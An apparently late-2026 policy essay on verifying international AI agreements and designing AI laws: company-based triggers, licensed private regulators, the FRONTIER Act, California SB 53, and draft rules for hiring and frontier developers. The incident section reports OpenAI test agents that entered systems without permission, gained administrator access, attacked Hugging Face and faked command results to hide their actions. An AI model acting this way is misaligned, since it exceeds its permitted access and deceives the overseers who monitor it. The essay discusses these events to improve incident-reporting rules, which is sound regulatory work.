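Checks that are good enough for a domestic regulator may not be good enough for a treaty. A company that deceives its own government risks fines, and its managers may risk prison. A state that breaks a treaty has less to fear and far more resources, including laboratories where it can take chips apart.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. States have to confirm that the computing their rivals declare follows the rules, and that their rivals have no undeclared large-scale computing. Fingerprints and proofs help only with the first task, because nobody publishes them for a secret data centre. The paper proposes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors that measure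 things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

The last three need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras. The other options need more time:

- **Devices added to existing hardware.** Harack and colleagues think states could design, build and install some of these after as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one type, before anyone fits it to existing chips.
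- **New features inside chips.** Harack and colleagues expect several years to pass before new chips make up a meaningful share of the world's AI computing. States would also struggle to prove that the features had no hidden purpose.

Harack and colleagues also judged which kinds of agreement states could verify immediately and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Immediately | After five years of serious effort |
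|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Their plan for data centres resembles the secret hiring test. Each state's data centres would commit to the code, models and data they used. The state would later reveal these inside a neutral data centre that all parties had built and secured together. Computers there would check the material against the commitments, run the other side's secret tests and release only the verdicts. Chips with protected modes already exist, but Scher and Thiergart warn that current ones may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

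The five-year estimate assumes political will as well as technical success. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round the chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress.

Verification technology was still immature in late 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from several countries including China, called for more research and testing. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a forum post whose writer disclaims any expertise, concluded that an immediate pause in training would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

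Some researchers therefore favour the simpler goal of confirming that data centres only run approved models and don't train new ones. Scher and Thiergart describe one way to do this without reading anyone's code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the small amounts of text needed to answer users' questions, but not the huge amounts of data that groups must constantly exchange to train a large model together. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on this goal alone. Checking the training itself is harder, but it would let states permit some training and limit the rest.

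## Combining the approaches in one law

Every law has a trigger, which determines who it covers, and a duty, which is what they must do. The two can be of different kinds. New York City's hiring law is triggered by a task, since it covers employers that use automated tools to choose among candidates, but its duty concerns outputs, since those employers must have an auditor compare selection rates. A legislator could also require an output test above a certain number of users, or an inspection above a certain level of spending.

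A company needs to know whether a law applies to it before anyone starts an inquiry, so the law can use a figure from the company's accounts as the trigger, even if that figure is a poor guide to danger. The duty can then address the danger itself. The trigger can be cruder when the duty is lighter. A law that wrongly covers 50 harmless companies does little damage if each has to file a two-page report, but a lot if each has to wait for a licence.

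A legal duty should not be triggered by facts that developers would discover only by complying with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use characteristics of the company to decide when regulation applies. Their sample wording, from July 2025, covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A law could instead count only spending on computing, or combine spending with a compute threshold. They don't settle what covered companies would have to do, which could range from publishing safety information to accepting supervision as close as that of nuclear plants.

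They base their argument on a comparison between drugs and banks. A manufacturer can do little to make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI service is more like a bank's product, because its safety depends on the developer's monitoring and security as well as on the weights. Rules on the company can also cover theft of a training method or sabotage by staff, neither of which is a property of a model. Nobody has to define a "new model" either, because the developer reports at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or running.

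A company could try to evade such a law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that other areas of law already have tests for common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. Such tests depend on good drafting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the largest developers, counts the spending of a developer's affiliates, but its definition covers only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. Adding "directly or" before that phrase would fix the gap.

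A more serious objection is that a small company might build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer, beyond making critical infrastructure harder to attack. California's legislature similarly accepts, in the findings of its law on frontier developers, that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

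The FRONTIER Act leaves another gap because it sets a revenue threshold as well as a spending threshold. Its duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A research company that spent $3 billion on AI and sold nothing would be exempt from both duties, although outsiders would know less about its models than about any product on sale.

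### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed that governments set the outcomes and leave supervision to private firms. For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum accident rate. The government would license private regulators that showed they could achieve it, and every company would have to buy supervision from one. These regulators would write the detailed rules, check their clients and compete to find better methods. They could pay more for scarce engineers than a government agency can, and change their rules faster.

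The main weakness is that companies would choose and pay their own supervisors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to check the supervisors' results and withdraw their licences. That could work for car accidents, which are common enough to measure. It works badly for catastrophes, because a lax supervisor and a strict one would have equally clean records until the first disaster.

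*Both Eyes Open* (2023), a game-theory study by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, warns governments against rewarding private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would adjust their conduct to how hard the regulators looked, which would discourage regulators from developing better methods. The study recommends rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have caught.

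The FRONTIER Act contains a similar incentive. The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations", and the very largest developers would have to hire one. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to carry out its recommendations. But the developer would still choose its verifier, and safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree about how to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and the developer could hire the more lenient one.

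### Approval before release

The argument for advance approval, like the system for aircraft, is strongest when a release is irreversible, as with open weights.

However, a model can do harm before its release. Most of the OpenAI agents that investigators examined after the attack on Hugging Face ran on a prototype not meant for release, so a law requiring approval before release would not have covered it. A law could instead require approval before training or internal testing, but officials would then have to judge large numbers of experiments, often with no finished model to examine. Officials also have a reason to delay approval, because the public will blame them for a disaster they approved but rarely for benefits that arrived late.

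The FRONTIER Act would let developers proceed unless the government stopped them. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. This power would cover internal models, but the Secretary would first have to learn of the danger. Verifiers would have 72 hours to refer such a risk, but only the very largest developers would have a verifier.

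### Current laws and bills

The table covers each measure's rules for developers of general-purpose models, as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Trigger | Main duties | Evidence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** (in force) | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Developer's documents; the Commission can demand access to the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
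| **California SB 53** (in force) | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report critical incidents within 15 days | Developer's own reports; whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Much the same as California's | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Developer's own reports to a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
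| **FRONTIER Act** (House bill) | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP; two higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending | Incident reports for all; a framework and yearly audit for large developers; a licensed verifier for the largest | Auditors' access to unredacted records, staff and systems | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| **Senate draft** (under negotiation) | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks; the government may block a release | Government testing, with the tester in dispute | Not announced |
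| **China's generative AI rules** (in force) | Offering a service to the public that could influence public opinion | Pass a security assessment and register before launch | Test answers and samples of training data | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

Both congressional proposals could still change. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on July 23 and referred to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of the bill's sponsors wanted to add rules on containing models during tests. On November 19, Trahan, another sponsor, published a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The table describes the July text. The Senate negotiators had published no text when Stan described their plans in September,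 and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

The penalties differ more than they appear to in the table. For a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum penalty is $300 million, while California's is $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of turnover. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would add up to the EU's maximum after 300 days.

China's rules are the only ones in the table with numerical limits on outputs. A technical standard issued by China's cybersecurity standards committee in 2024 requires at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more answers to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything. Much of what counts as unacceptable is political, but a country with different aims could use the same structure. The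 rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not have covered OpenAI's prototype.

SB 53 relies heavily on documents that developers write themselves. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties: publishing a framework, reporting on new models, sending risk assessments to the state and reporting critical incidents. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied this and said the wording of its framework had been ambiguous. Regulators will struggle to enforce commitments that have more than one reasonable interpretation. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks.

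The House bill has drafting problems of its own. Officials could raise its thresholds but not lower them, even though better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Two of its clauses on redaction also conflict. One requires developers to send the government an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions, but the other gives officials only a redacted version of the yearly audit. Officials need the full text to judge whether the redactions were justified.

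### The incident California's law missed

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". In August 2026 a state emergency official told a legislative hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company chose to disclose it.

The law recognises four kinds of incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of them require actual harm: theft of the weights or loss of control that injures someone, and a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but it has three conditions:

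- **The model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring.** In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden their actions. The faked command results that investigators later found strengthen the case for deception.
- **This happened outside a test designed to produce such deception.** The condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company.
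- **It demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".** This is the hardest to prove. The attack caused limited financial damage and no injuries, and people disagree about how much it revealed about future disasters.

A developer therefore has to answer difficult questions about an incident before it knows whether it must report the incident, even though the report is meant to help answer those questions. The evidence of deception became public only because OpenAI had given investigators access.

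The California State Assembly's analysis shows that late amendments limited some of the categories to incidents that cause harm. Sparing companies from reporting trivial events is a reasonable aim, but SB 53 requires little more than the date and a short description, so a broader definition would have added little work. New York and Illinois repeated the mistake by adopting the same definition. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, notes that California's choices in carrying out the law affect AI governance well beyond the state.

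In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024.

The FRONTIER Act removes the harm requirement for stolen weights and loss of control, but it doesn't define "loss of control". A developer could argue that it never lost control of agents it was able to switch off. The Act's 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer has learned enough to believe that an incident has occurred, which favours developers with poor monitoring. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

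A definition based on events that appear in a system's logs would avoid most of these problems:

> A developer must report any event in which a model, during training, testing or use, enters a system or network it had no permission to enter, disables or falsifies monitoring, or continues to act after an instruction to stop. It must also report any unauthorised access to a model's weights. An event is reportable whether or not it causes harm. The deadline runs from when the developer learned of the event, or would have learned of it with reasonable monitoring.

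OpenAI's agents met this definition when they reached the internet, before they attacked anyone. The definition would also cover minor events, such as an agent opening the wrong internal folder. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine reports and submit them periodically, which would suit minor events. Developers could have 72 hours to send a brief notice if a model reached someone else's system or gained administrator access to the developer's own, and could list everything else in a monthly summary. Administrator access should require the 72-hour notice because OpenAI's agents had gained it in an internal breach weeks before the attack.

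### An outline for hiring

If a retailer uses AI to score job applicants, the law can start with rules for that task, then require tests of the outputs, and allow inspection of the model only if the tests reveal a problem.

1. **Declaration.** Every employer with at least 250 staff states each year whether its recruiters see an automated score, ranking or evaluation before they decide on an applicant. The regulator checks a random sample of the answers. New York City left this question to employers, and few published audits.

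2. **Trigger for an audit.** The employer answers yes and receives at least 2,000 applications a year. The number comes from the statistics. If 30% of 1,000 men and 20% of 1,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.67 and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.78, entirely below the 0.80 guideline. With half as many applicants the interval would extend to 0.83, and the auditor could not rule out compliance. Smaller employers remain subject to ordinary discrimination law.

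3. **Records.** The employer keeps every application, score and decision for two years, along with each version of the instruction and the cut-off. Goyal and colleagues found that fairness audits benefit more from data than from access to the model, so the law should secure the data first.

4. **Output tests.** An auditor chosen by the regulator calculates selection rates and submits matched pairs of CVs. A levy on the employers covered pays for this, so auditors have no reason to please the companies they check.

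5. **Duty to explain.** A ratio below 0.80 requires the employer to justify whatever caused the gap or stop using it. An automatic fine would be simpler, but it could push employers to set a lower cut-off for women, and the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-offs by sex or race. A clear gap between matched CVs is different, because the applicants differ only in name, so the regulator can treat it as a breach.

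6. **Inspection.** If the employer can't explain the gap, the auditor may test the model more deeply in a secure enclave. The developer gets involved only in the few cases where its secrets might matter.

7. **Remedy.** The employer reconsiders the applicants it wrongly rejected, even if it took reasonable care. Its precautions affect only the size of the fine.

### An outline for a frontier developer

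Selection rates have no equivalent for catastrophic risk, so this outline relies more on access and on acting early.

| Part | Draft rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The company and everyone it controls, directly or indirectly, spent $1 billion on AI development in a year, or trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator can add a smaller developer if tests show that its model has a listed dangerous ability. | Either figure is enough, so a company with no sales is still covered. The power to add developers covers small but dangerous models. |
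| **Ability tests** | The developer tests a model in a sealed environment before staff use it for other work, and again before release. | Internal models can do harm, and their safeguards are often off. |
| **Evaluators** | The regulator assigns evaluators from a licensed pool, and a levy on developers pays them. They have access like an employee's and choose their own questions. | Developers can't shop for a lenient evaluator or exclude awkward subjects. |
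| **Secrecy** | The regulator's staff read the full report. The developer must justify each cut to the public version. | Trade secrets stay protected, and someone outside the company can check the conclusions. |
| **Incidents** | The developer reports events under the definition above, and keeps the logs and a working copy of every model involved. | Investigators at OpenAI could not rerun the model behind most of the agents. |
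| **Release** | Publishing weights requires approval. For a hosted service, the developer only has to submit its test results. | A developer can withdraw a service but can't recall weights that others have downloaded. |
| **Emergency power** | The regulator can suspend any use of a model for 45 days, subject to rapid review by a court. | A fine after a catastrophe comes too late, while a time limit restrains officials. |
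| **Penalties** | Fines are a percentage of turnover, the company must carry insurance, and executives who knowingly conceal an incident face prosecution. | A fine can't exceed what the company owns, and a fixed sum means little to a large one. |

The evaluators' part would be the hardest because few people have the skills. The regulator could start with the two or three largest developers and expand as it trained more people. The spending figure will also need regular review, and the regulator should be able to lower it as well as raise it.

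Different legislatures could pass the two rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on frontier developers, but would preserve state laws on how companies use AI. California could then pass the hiring rule while Congress regulated frontier developers. But if Congress overrode state laws on frontier developers and the federal law was weakly enforced, states could no longer make up for it with their own rules.
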